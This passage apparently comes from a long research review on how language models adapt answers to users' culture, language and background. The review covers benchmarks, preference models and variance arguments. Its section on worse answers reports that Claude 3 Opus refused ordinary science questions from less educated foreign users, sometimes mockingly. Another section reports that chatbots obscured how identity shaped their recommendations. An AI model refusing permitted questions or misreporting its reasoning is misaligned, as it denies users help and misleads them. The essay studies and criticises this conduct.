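The language of a request is the one cue an assistant always has. When Miao and colleagues translated CAPRI's price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese, the larger Qwen model identified the country almost every time, but it still answered in US dollars in 29% of cases when language was the only cue and in 5% when there were two others.

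Prompting in Persian greatly improved some models' handling of taarof, but other studies give less reason to rely on language. In *CULEMO* (2025), which tested how older models interpret emotions across cultures, naming the country as well as using its language raised accuracy by between 1 point (GPT-4 in Spanish) and 21 points (GPT-4 in Hindi). Using a local language also doesn't necessarily bring out local knowledge. *NaijaFacts* (2026) reports that eight models were about 30 points less accurate on facts about Nigeria in English, and that a deficit persisted in every language tested.

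*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a survey of 598 people that compared European Americans with Latin Americans. Participants rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans favoured "engaging" emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, which tie people together, while European Americans favoured "disengaging" ones, such as pride, which assert the individual.

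Six models then answered the same questions 190 times each while playing a European American, a Mexican or a Chilean. The Mexican and Chilean versions were in Spanish, as in the human survey. The researchers gave a model a point for each human pattern it reproduced and subtracted one for each it reversed. When they switched the Latin American prompts from Spanish to English, all six scores rose. GPT-4o mini went from 3 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 2 to 6, and the other four rose by one to three points.

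Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that models have absorbed more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish. That may be right, but models may instead use the six-point scale differently in Spanish. Every score that changed came from a comparison between the Latin American and European American roles, while patterns within one group stayed the same. In the original set-up, those two roles also answered in different languages, so if models do use the scale differently, putting both roles in English would improve the match without drawing on better knowledge.

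On either explanation, Spanish didn't bring the answers closer to Latin American norms. Knowing that a user was American wouldn't have been enough either, because all six models played the European American as favouring engaging emotions, the reverse of what people reported. These were role-plays, so they don't show directly how a model would advise a Mexican user about a quarrel with a friend, but they make it risky to assume that a fluent Spanish reply suits the user's culture.

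### Worse answers for some users

A user's background should make no difference to most factual questions. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether it does. The researchers, who work at MIT, put a short first-person biography before each multiple-choice question and varied the writer's education, English proficiency and country. They used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. One part of the study compared biographies that differed in education and country, with these results on the science questions:

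| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points when the biography described a less educated Iranian, far more than when the user was only less educated or only Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed in this comparison, although it fell two or three points with another set of less educated biographies. Llama did worse with every biography, including the educated American's, so much of its loss may come from the extra text rather than the user's background. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography suggested a non-native speaker of English.

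Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% in both cases. A manual review found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated ones. One refusal began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words". Claude also declined questions from less educated Iranian or Russian users on subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power. MIT News' *Study* notes that it answered the same questions correctly for other people.

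These results are now historical, since all three models date from early 2024 and there seems to be no published rerun on current ones. The biographies were also heavy-handed. GPT-4 wrote many of them when asked for someone "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English", and real users seldom introduce themselves that way. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of conveying identity to seven models and found that highly explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than subtler ones. The MIT figures therefore probably overstate what most users would have experienced even then.

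Newer evidence on second-language writers shows similar but smaller effects. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at controlled levels of fluency, then collected replies from 34 open-weight models. The replies mirrored weak vocabulary and organisation, but not spelling mistakes. Each extra point on a four-point fluency scale raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, depending on the aspect of fluency. A weak writer may lose a little on several aspects at once. Some of that loss could come from meaning lost in translation, though human raters judged that most of the meaning survived.

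A user may have more trouble understanding a chatbot's reply than the chatbot has understanding the request. In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026), a very small study, four participants found that a chatbot understood their short, fragmented English, but one of them had trouble with the vocabulary in its replies.

Chatbots may also answer less accurately in some languages than in others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that every model scored lowest on Hindi among six regional groups. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 82% of Hindi news questions correctly, compared with 96% of those for the US and Canada. Gemini 3 Flash had a smaller gap, at 90% and 97%. The groups differed in both language and news, so it's unclear how much of each gap is due to language.

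### Names, dialect and stereotyped recommendations

Tonneau and colleagues ran a broader test of advice from GPT-5.2 and two small open models, using 14.8 million prompts. The questions were about symptoms, starting salaries and legal disputes, including ones over employment, and they chose cases in which race and gender shouldn't affect the answer. They conveyed race through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label.

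How a prompt signalled race affected the answers more than which race it signalled. When prompts used the same type of cue, the answers changed in nearly the same way for Black and White users, with an average correlation of 0.98. For the same group under different cues, the correlation was 0.66. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users. A company that tested its assistant only with names could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about how the assistant treats speakers of a dialect.

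OLMo 2, one of the small models, never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, but it showed the largest differences of the three between its answers to dialect prompts and its answers to the same questions in standard English. Its advice changed without any measurable guess about who was asking. The two-step account at the start of this section doesn't cover such cases, and forbidding a system to infer race wouldn't prevent them.

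Recommendations are harder to judge than salaries because people often want them to suit their tastes. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users had stated their identity or only hinted at it. The pattern held for four American racial groups. A user who mentions their background to get a relevant suggestion may welcome some tailoring, but someone who revealed it in passing hasn't asked for it. Either user may have quite different tastes from their group, and a profile based on the group can easily hide that.

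### Silent adaptation, stated adaptation or none

Once a system has guessed a user's background, it can adapt without comment, adapt and state its assumption, or leave the guess out of the answer. For the gratin, a system that adapts without comment tells the engineer "180 °C", and one that states its assumption adds "I assumed Celsius". A system that doesn't adapt could give everyone "180 °C (about 350 °F)", which adds only a few characters and makes the guess unnecessary. But it couldn't write a dinner note that suits every kind of boss as compactly.

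Silent adaptation is quick, and it's tolerable when users can spot a mistake. The engineer will notice the wrong unit as soon as she looks at her oven. But a person who gets a stereotyped list of restaurants finds it plausible and can't tell that someone else's would have been different. An answer about contested history likewise doesn't show that the language of the question affected it. *Same question, different history* (2026) warns that a class in Lisbon that asks in Portuguese who invented a technology may get the Brazilian aviator Santos-Dumont, while a class that asks in English may not.

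Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. The most useful thing to disclose is the assumption behind the answer. If the chatbot says "I assumed Celsius", the engineer knows what to correct, whereas "I assumed you're French" would be true but wouldn't help her. Naming the unit also spares users a discussion of their ethnicity or origins when they only wanted a cooking temperature.

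However, a disclosure has to be accurate, and current evidence on this is discouraging. In Kantharuban and colleagues' study, chatbots obscured the influence of identity when users asked about it. A model like OLMo 2 may not even have an assumption to report, since dialect changed its advice without a guess about race. Disclosure is more feasible when a system explicitly infers the user's background before answering, because it can then tell the user what it inferred. To find effects that occur without an explicit inference, developers have to send the same question with and without a cue and compare the answers.

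A system should usually not change the substance of a factual answer to suit the user, though it might use simpler words or a different unit. Stored profiles make this harder. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes how they can pull factual answers towards content that fits the user but is wrong. Which details about the user should affect the answer also depends on the question. Tonneau and colleagues included the user's location in every legal prompt because the law varies by place, but treated any effect of race as bias. Likewise, an assistant advising the engineer on unpaid overtime needs to know that she works in Illinois, but her French spelling mistakes should not affect its advice.

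## Building default preferences from data about a culture

Once a system has a user's background, it still needs to estimate what people with that background usually want. A culture-indexed preference model uses group data to supply this estimate, P(m | u, b).

There are strong reasons to build default preferences from data about a culture. Users don't have to answer any questions, and the system can use the preferences from the first message, when it has little else to go on. They also replace a default that already suits some users better than others.

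### How developers build one

Developers choose a label, usually a country, then gather data for it. Surveys such as the World Values Survey record what people say about themselves. Guides such as the Cultural Atlas, an online reference with a profile of each country, describe customs. Some researchers instead use software to extract statements about groups from social media.

Attaching survey data to a culture's label mostly means counting answers. If 70% of a country's respondents choose one answer, the developer can store the 70–30 split, or store only the popular answer and lose the other 30%. A guide to the culture usually contains no such split. It may include advice that hosts open gifts after guests leave, but not how many hosts do.

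The last step is to make the system use the data. The easiest way is to name the country in the prompt and rely on what the model has already learned. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using four models and 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured how far each model answer was from the country's survey answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much each kind of prompt reduced that distance compared with a plain question in English.

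| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language, no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model plays a person from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Model predicts what such a person would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between about 0.31 and 0.37. Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country therefore closed about 2% of the gap, and asking it for a prediction closed about 21%. No prompt could have closed the gap completely, because the researchers compared a single answer with a whole spread of human answers. Three of the four models were clearly better at predicting a country's opinions than at adapting to a user from that country. That isn't necessarily a fault, since the prompt didn't ask them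 to adapt, and it would be strange for a model to change its views on religion for every Egyptian user. But a developer can't assume that a model will answer according to a country's values because that country is in the user's profile.

Developers can also fine-tune a model on the survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and respondents from 14 countries. The models' answers moved 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100 closer to those of real respondents, but changing the country label now hardly changed the answers. On a 100-point measure of how much answers differ between countries, real respondents scored 37.9 and the original models scored 17.5 to 31.2. Every fine-tuned version scored below 11, and one version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5.

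Scoring models by how many respondents they match helps to explain this, because it favours a model that ignores the minority. Suppose 70% of a group prefers one answer and 30% the other. A model that always gives the popular answer matches 70% of respondents, while one that varies its answers in the same proportions as the group matches only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. When most countries share a popular answer, this scoring favours giving that answer everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models chose the most common human answer more often than people do. Larger models may have the same problem. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), whose experiments include a 70-billion-parameter model, also concludes that fine-tuning on surveys erases differences between cultures.

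A third option is to put the cultural data into a reward model, a separate model that scores answers so that developers can train the language model towards the better ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built 8,576 test cases covering ten cultures, each with one suitable answer and three unsuitable ones. The best reward model chose correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Questions about values were the hardest. Removing the name of the culture, or translating or rephrasing the answer, changed the weaker reward models' scores more than altering the custom the answer described. A language model trained on such scores could learn to mention Japan often without describing Japanese customs correctly. Training one small reward model to write out culturally specific criteria before judging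 raised its result from 62.6% to 78.8%.

Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it, as *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) does. To find out what to adjust, its method turns survey questions into dilemmas. For example, a question about the importance of religion becomes a decision about workplace policy.

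That conversion matters because a model's survey answers predict its advice poorly. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models about their values and then had them rate possible actions in everyday situations. For example, they paired a question about how important family is with a situation in which a spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in. The correlation between stated values and preferred actions was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Developers could therefore train a model to give the typical Mexican answer about family and barely change its advice about the parents.

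### DVMap and finer labels

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that for some survey questions, a respondent's religion, income or occupation predicted the answer better than their country did. Their method therefore uses a profile of eleven attributes: country, gender, age, marital status, parenthood, income bracket, occupation, type of work, education, religion and language.

The training data come from World Values Survey respondents in ten countries, who answered 16 questions about their values. When several respondents have the same profile, the researchers check whether they agree, using Shannon entropy:

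H = −Σ p log p

Here *p* is the share of those respondents who gave a particular answer, and the sum runs over all the answers. The researchers kept a pairing of profile and question only if H was zero, meaning that everyone with the profile gave the same answer. This left them with 56,152 examples.

Zhu and colleagues overstate the agreement in these data by describing them as high-consensus. Only about a third of the samples shared a profile with another respondent. In the rest, the "group" was one person, so disagreement was impossible.

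The researchers then train a language model to predict the answer from the profile. The model first identifies which attributes are relevant to the question, then compares each option with the profile and chooses one. It makes several attempts at each question. Attempts that match the respondent's answer receive a reward, and training makes the reasoning behind the more successful attempts more likely.

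In one example, a highly educated, non-religious Chinese woman is asked whether she wants to make her parents proud. The untrained model predicted that someone so independent would reject her family's expectations, while the trained model correctly predicted that she would still want to honour them.

On people whose profiles were not in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter version of DVMap got 48.6% of answers right, compared with 48.5% for GPT-4o and 45.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Matching a much larger model is a respectable result, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DVMap still got more than half the answers wrong. Many of its wrong answers were close, such as "agree" for "strongly agree". The filter helped modestly. In tests on a smaller model, accuracy was 47.9% with the filter and 46.5% when the researchers kept the disputed profiles and used the majority answer.

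DVMap also improved accuracy by 5.3 points in eight countries that were absent from the training data. It presumably learned something about age, religion or income that holds across borders, which a table of national averages could not provide. But accuracy fell steeply on questions where people disagreed more.

The eleven attributes are also a practical problem for a chat assistant. Finer labels may improve P(m | u, b), but they make P(b | u) much harder to estimate. On the first message, the assistant might be able to identify the employee's language and perhaps their country, but probably not their income bracket or whether they have children. Many people would object to being asked about these before getting help with a dinner invitation. DVMap has so far only predicted multiple-choice answers, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether it can help a model write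 in a way that suits the person.

### Learning a group's values from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from what people do, rather than from what they say about themselves in surveys. The algorithm is given a record of people's choices and searches for a reward function (a set of numerical weights on features of the situation) that would make those choices sensible. An AI agent can then use the weights to make its own choices, including in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

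Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested this with 300 Americans, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each person played a cook in a video game and earned points by delivering onion soup. Another cook, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for onions. Players could pass onions across a "cooperation bridge", but this took time they could have used to make their own soup.

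In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The algorithm trained on Latino players therefore put a higher value on having an onion on the bridge. The agent with those weights also favoured sharing more in six new kitchen layouts, and donated more in a separate task with money instead of onions.

The money task is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers themselves told the system that "the other cook has an onion" and "the other person has money" were the same kind of thing. They also never checked whether Latino and White people differ in that task. The agents had learned group averages, and the typical spread between players within each group was at least twice the gap between those averages. An agent that treated every Latino player as a sharer would therefore often be wrong.

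Learning from behaviour avoids the gap between what people tell an interviewer and what they do, but it still requires group labels. Somebody had to sort the players into Latino and White before the algorithm could learn about either group. The method also needs a record of choices that makes clear what the options were and what the person gives up by choosing each one. A kitchen game provides this, but an assistant that sees only the employee's finished emails has no record of which other versions they considered or why they rejected them.

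### What CultureLens found

A more direct test of group data is whether it improves a model's advice. Arif and colleagues built the CultureLens benchmark to test this. They used a language model to split the Cultural Atlas's profiles of 75 countries into individual norms and write a scenario for each, 9,261 in all. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the Atlas, the host should put it aside and open it later.

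The researchers gave the scenarios to three open models, sometimes naming the country, sometimes stating the norm, and sometimes stating a false norm that reversed the real one. The models either gave advice in their own words or chose between two options. Two other language models judged whether the free-form advice matched the Atlas. Human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time and were usually more lenient when they disagreed. The table shows how often free-form advice matched, with multiple-choice scores in brackets.

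| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country or norm | 43.7% (69.9%) | 40.4% (77.8%) | 51.9% (75.9%) |
| Country | 58.2% (75.6%) | 63.2% (83.7%) | 74.5% (87.3%) |
| True norm | 76.0% (85.6%) | 77.4% (97.8%) | 82.4% (95.3%) |
| Country and true norm | 92.6% (93.4%) | 93.1% (98.1%) | 95.5% (98.3%) |
| Country and false norm | 17.6% (36.0%) | 16.2% (29.1%) | 42.9% (44.0%) |

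Naming the country helped every model, far more with free-form advice than with multiple choice. Multiple-choice scores were also much higher, because models often picked the right behaviour from a list but did not suggest it in their own advice. Even when Llama picked the right option for a named country, its free-form advice matched that option only 65% of the time.

For 3,495 of the scenarios, the researchers could also state the value behind the norm, such as tradition or humility, which is roughly what a survey-based model would supply. Prompts that gave only the value led to suitable free-form advice no more often overall than prompts that gave only the country, but prompts that gave both did better than the country alone by 8 to 13 points. Asked how someone in Hungary should spend a free weekend, Gemma suggested thermal baths, reading and walks. When the prompt also mentioned the relevant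 value, Gemma put visiting family first, as the Atlas does. Adding the value helped Gemma choose among things it already associated with Hungary.

When no country was named, the models' advice matched the Atlas 22 to 26 points more often for the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand than for the other 70 countries, which shows that the models assume the customs of those five. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7 to 9 points. The researchers read 45 of the mismatched answers for the other countries, and nearly all recommended something specific, such as calling a colleague by their first name, filling a silence in a meeting or treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional.

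The researchers also found signs of this default inside the models. A language model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, and the researchers compared these numbers just before the answer began, with and without the country's name. In all three models, naming the United States changed the numbers less than naming any of the other 74 countries. The average change for countries outside the English-speaking five was 1.4 to 1.9 times as large. Countries whose names caused bigger changes also tended to gain more from being named, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. New Zealand had only the 31st-smallest change in Gemma, so the default seems to be American rather than English-speaking. These correlations can't prove that the internal default causes the poor advice, but they fit the pattern in the answers well.

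Stating a false norm did more harm than giving no information. The models might have lacked enough knowledge of the countries to detect the error, so Arif and colleagues looked at cases that each model had answered correctly from the country's name alone. In Llama and Gemma, they blocked the later stages of processing from reading the false norm. This raised the share of these cases in which the model's advice was correct from 25.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 17.6% to 85.7% for Gemma. Qwen's design ruled out this technique, so the researchers overwrote its internal representation of the norm instead, and its share rose from 53.3% to 93.4%. The same interventions helped much less in cases that the models had got wrong from the country's name alone. In most cases, then, the models still had the relevant knowledge, but the false statement had overridden it.

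How the prompt introduced the false norm mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Matching advice fell to between 5% and 7.5% when they attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, and rose to between 43% and 91% when the user expressed doubt about it. This is a problem for any system that looks up customs in a database and adds them to the prompt, because a mistaken entry will look like a passage from a reliable guide.

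Training on correct answers alone made the models even more likely to accept false norms. Adding examples of answers that corrected a false norm worked much better and raised matching advice to between 85% and 93%, even for eight countries absent from the training data. But the models then followed true norms slightly less often. They also became less likely to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario, which is a problem if that person is the user and doesn't share the custom.

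### Culture as something people do

All these scores measure agreement with the Cultural Atlas, and they are useful only if a list of norms can represent a culture. Zhou and colleagues doubt this in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which treats identity and culture as things people create when they interact rather than fixed properties that produce their behaviour.

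One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. Lupe asks Patricia, in Spanish, what she is looking at. Patricia tells Lupe not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. Lupe is using Spanish to claim that she is authentically Mexican, and Patricia rejects the claim. Both reinforce the idea that good Spanish makes someone Mexican. An entry stating that Latina students speak Spanish would be true of both girls but wouldn't help explain their quarrel.

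The onion experiment offers some support for this view, although it had a different purpose. Players who received help from the other cook during the one-minute second round shared about twice as many onions in the third round as in the first. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in the first round. Oliveira and colleagues also cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher presented it as a local gift-giving tradition.

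Zhou and colleagues are even more critical of "facts" about groups that researchers mine from online text. Many people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", which is a habit. Americans also know and joke that Midwesterners say "pop", which is a belief about the habit. Text that discusses a culture mainly records such beliefs, often those of outsiders, such as travellers posting about culture shock. Researchers who mine this text are therefore largely collecting stereotypes. They also miss customs too ordinary for anyone to mention, and they may pick up outdated beliefs. For instance, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that grew out of the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in health care or universities.

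This objection is strongest against mined text and weaker against the World Values Survey, where people answer for themselves, though a survey records a culture only at the time of the interviews. The Cultural Atlas falls somewhere in between, since its profiles are general descriptions of a nation's habits.

Researchers in the field know about many of these problems. Of the 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, 40% listed covering only a few cultures as a limitation. About 28% reported that their labels were too coarse to capture variation within a group, 14% cited the risk of collecting stereotypes as if they were knowledge, and 12% reported that their data couldn't keep up with cultural change. Zhou and colleagues complain that acknowledging these limitations has led to little progress.

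They propose calling much of this work localization, the term software companies use for adapting a product to a particular market. The name matters because developers who localize a product have to specify what it does and whom it is for, which limits what they need to know. A recipe app might suggest local substitutes for an ingredient. A health chatbot may do better to adapt to how much medical vocabulary patients understand than to their nationality, and to avoid assumptions about their customs altogether. A company could adapt an email tool for its Osaka office by asking the staff there how they decline invitations from managers. That is a much smaller job than teaching a model "Japanese culture", and the staff could tell the company when the tool got it wrong.

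Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, agree that developers should work with narrow, clearly defined contexts, but they also want models to produce "thick" outputs that show an understanding of the situation. They borrow this idea from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid and that only someone who knows the context can tell them apart. They also argue that an answer must fit the context and intent of each request, so cultural alignment is a property of a single interaction, not of a model as a whole. A model could therefore score 90% on a cultural benchmark and still misread an individual user.

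If they are right, no culture-indexed model is enough by itself, because it fixes its answer for each group before the user types anything. They are much vaguer about what developers should build instead. They recommend ethnographic research and feedback from diverse users, which are sensible ways to evaluate a system, but they don't test whether a model designed on their principles understands people better.

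### When an imperfect default is better than none

Developers can accept most of these criticisms and still point out that a system needs some starting assumptions. Without cultural data, the models in CultureLens defaulted to American office etiquette. Naming the country improved the free-form advice of Llama and Gemma for 74 of the 75 countries, and of Qwen for all 75. This somewhat weakens the objection that national labels are crude, because a model given no label in effect applies an American one, which is wrong for most of the world.

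The benchmark's figures also give a rough idea of how many errors a database of customs could contain and still be useful. With the country and a true norm, Llama's advice matched 92.6% of the time, and with the country and a false norm, 17.6%. If a share *e* of the entries were false, the average would be

92.6 − 75.0 × e

This stays above the 58.2% that Llama achieved from the country alone until *e* reaches about 46%. The same calculation gives about 39% for Gemma and 40% for Qwen. On average, then, even a fairly bad database would be better than none. But if the errors are concentrated in the entries for a few little-documented countries, users asking about those countries would be better off without the database.

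The prompts in CultureLens named the country where the interaction took place, not the country the user came from. For a birthday party in Indonesia, the location is usually what matters, so an Australian guest needs the same advice as an Indonesian one. When Wedgwood and colleagues gave models the user's own country and asked about values, the answers moved only slightly towards that country's survey results, except Qwen's, which moved slightly away. The two studies used different models and different kinds of question, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, there is much better evidence for using group defaults to infer a place's customs than to infer a person's values.

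The dinner request involves both. If the employee works in Seoul, the assistant has good reason to address the boss by title and use honorific forms, since even an employee who dislikes formality will probably need them. Whether to apologise at length is a matter of preference, and a default drawn from other Koreans is much weaker evidence of what this employee wants.

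## How well a group label predicts one person

A system can predict a group's average answer exactly and still be wrong about every member. Suppose ten employees in a Seoul office rate how warm they want a refusal to be, from 1 (blunt) to 9 (effusive). Five choose 2 and five choose 8, so the average is 5. A system that writes every refusal at a warmth of 5 matches the group's average but misses each employee's preference by 3 points.

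Averages also make labels look more informative than they are. When researchers average the answers of 1,000 people in each country, most of the differences between individuals cancel out, leaving mainly the differences between countries. A model given only the country can match those averages closely even if country is a weak predictor of any one person's answers.

The usual measure of how much a label reveals about individuals is the share of variance it explains. Variance is the average squared distance between people's answers and the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the error a system would typically make by guessing the mean for everybody. If a label explains a share R² of the variance, guessing the mean of each person's group instead multiplies the typical error by

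√(1 − R²)

If country explained 12% of the variance in an answer, knowing a person's country would reduce the typical error by about 6% (√0.88 ≈ 0.94). On a ten-point question with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the system's typical error would fall from 2.5 points to about 2.35. To halve the error, a label would have to explain 75% of the variance.

### The dispute over nations

Psychologists have argued for years about how much a person's country explains their values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared value priorities in three datasets that used different questionnaires and together included about 169,000 people. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, another had representative samples from 19 European countries, and the third came from the World Values Survey in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than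 disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining values were wrong. They also found that values varied much more among people within a country than between countries.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes the opposing case from Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), who argue that nations are powerful cultural units that individuals organise around. In their view, a nation has a stronger effect than demographic differences within it or religions that cross borders.

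The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Akaliyski and colleagues compare nations with other labels, while Fischer and Schwartz compare differences between nations with differences between individuals. If country explained 12% of the variation and every other label explained 5%, country would be the best single label but would still leave most of the variation unexplained.

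*Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture* (Schwartz, 2014) responds to the variation within countries by proposing that a society's culture be treated as a system of norms that underlies and justifies how the society works. This definition doesn't assume that the society's members share the same values. It would help explain why group data is a better guide to a place's customs than to a person's values.

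(There is also some doubt about the measurements. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found the World Values Survey's value scales poorly comparable across countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. Some apparent differences between nations may therefore be differences in how people understand the questions.)

Wightman and colleagues provide newer data, but their figures are easy to misread. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek value questions from the European Social Survey, without giving them information about any user. They then compared each model's answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They gave each pair of person and model an alignment score between 0 and 1, which is higher when their answers are closer on the survey's scales.

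Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variance in these scores, depending on the model. Fifteen other characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and the other fifteen combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%.

These percentages are about how closely a model's answers match a person's, not how predictable that person's answers are, so they don't belong in the formula above. If a model answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, a person who answers 2 and a person who answers 8 get the same alignment score despite their opposite opinions, because both are three points away from the model. A label could therefore predict the score perfectly without showing which opinion the person holds.

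The study is more useful for showing which groups a model's defaults fit worst. Swedes were closest to the models on average and Bulgarians furthest, with a gap of 0.09 between them. Richer and more educated people were closer than poorer and less educated ones, and Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group studied. When the researchers reweighted the samples so that every country had a similar mix of people, the gaps between countries barely narrowed. That supports Akaliyski's side, since differences in wealth or education evidently don't account for the national gaps. But on the 21 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire, which concern abstract values rather than topics such as climate change or gay rights, country explained much less for most models. Wightman and colleagues conclude that their results support both sides, depending on which questions count as being about values.

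### Pulling people towards the centre of their group

If a label leaves most of the variation unexplained, a model that relies on it will give similar answers for people who are quite different. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this happens. They took 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and had seven models answer 55 of its questions for each respondent. In one condition, the models had no information about the person. In another, they had a profile with details such as age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, they had a short conversation in which such details came up.

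The alignment measure is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over all 1,000 people. A value of 1 means the two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The researchers measured homogenization by counting the people for whom the model's answers were closer to the centre of their demographic group than their own answers were. The centre is the median answer of the group's real members to each question. For a human benchmark, they replaced the model's answers with those of another real member of the same group, which were closer to the centre about 50% of the time, as expected by chance.

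| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Alignment, career / investment conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
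| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles improved alignment for five of the seven models. With a profile, GPT-5.1 also placed 80.8% of people closer to their group's centre than they really were. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models became more accurate by replacing individuals with group prototypes. To check that the group labels were responsible, they shuffled the labels among people 10,000 times. In the same five models, the shift towards the real groups was stronger than chance for all six attributes tested.

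The weak point in this argument is the 50% benchmark. A model that has only a label has no information about how a person differs from others with the same label, so its best guess is near the group's centre. An ideal guesser would place everyone there and get a homogenization rate close to 100%. The human benchmark corresponds to guessing that someone answers like a randomly chosen member of their group, which is less accurate, so a model could reach the "human" rate by guessing worse. If answers within the group have variance σ², guessing the mean gives an average squared error of σ². Guessing a random member's answer gives 2σ², because that answer varies too, so the typical error is about 41% larger.

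The shuffling test doesn't settle the matter, because it shows only that the models use the labels. That is what a profile is for.

Zhong and colleagues have better evidence of stereotyping in a less prominent measure, the ratio of the differences between groups in a model's answers to the real differences. A model that guessed well would have a ratio of about 1. With profiles, QwQ-32B exaggerated the differences by 77%, and DeepSeek V3 and the two Qwen2.5 models by 40% to 46%, which is stereotyping in the ordinary sense. GPT-5.1 had a high homogenization rate, but its ratio was 0.95, so it didn't exaggerate how much groups differ.

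Without the profile, GPT-5.1 had an alignment score of 0.584, presumably because people everywhere answer many of the questions in similar ways. The profile raised that score by only 0.029. It helped Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B much more, whose scores without it were much lower.

### What the conversations contained

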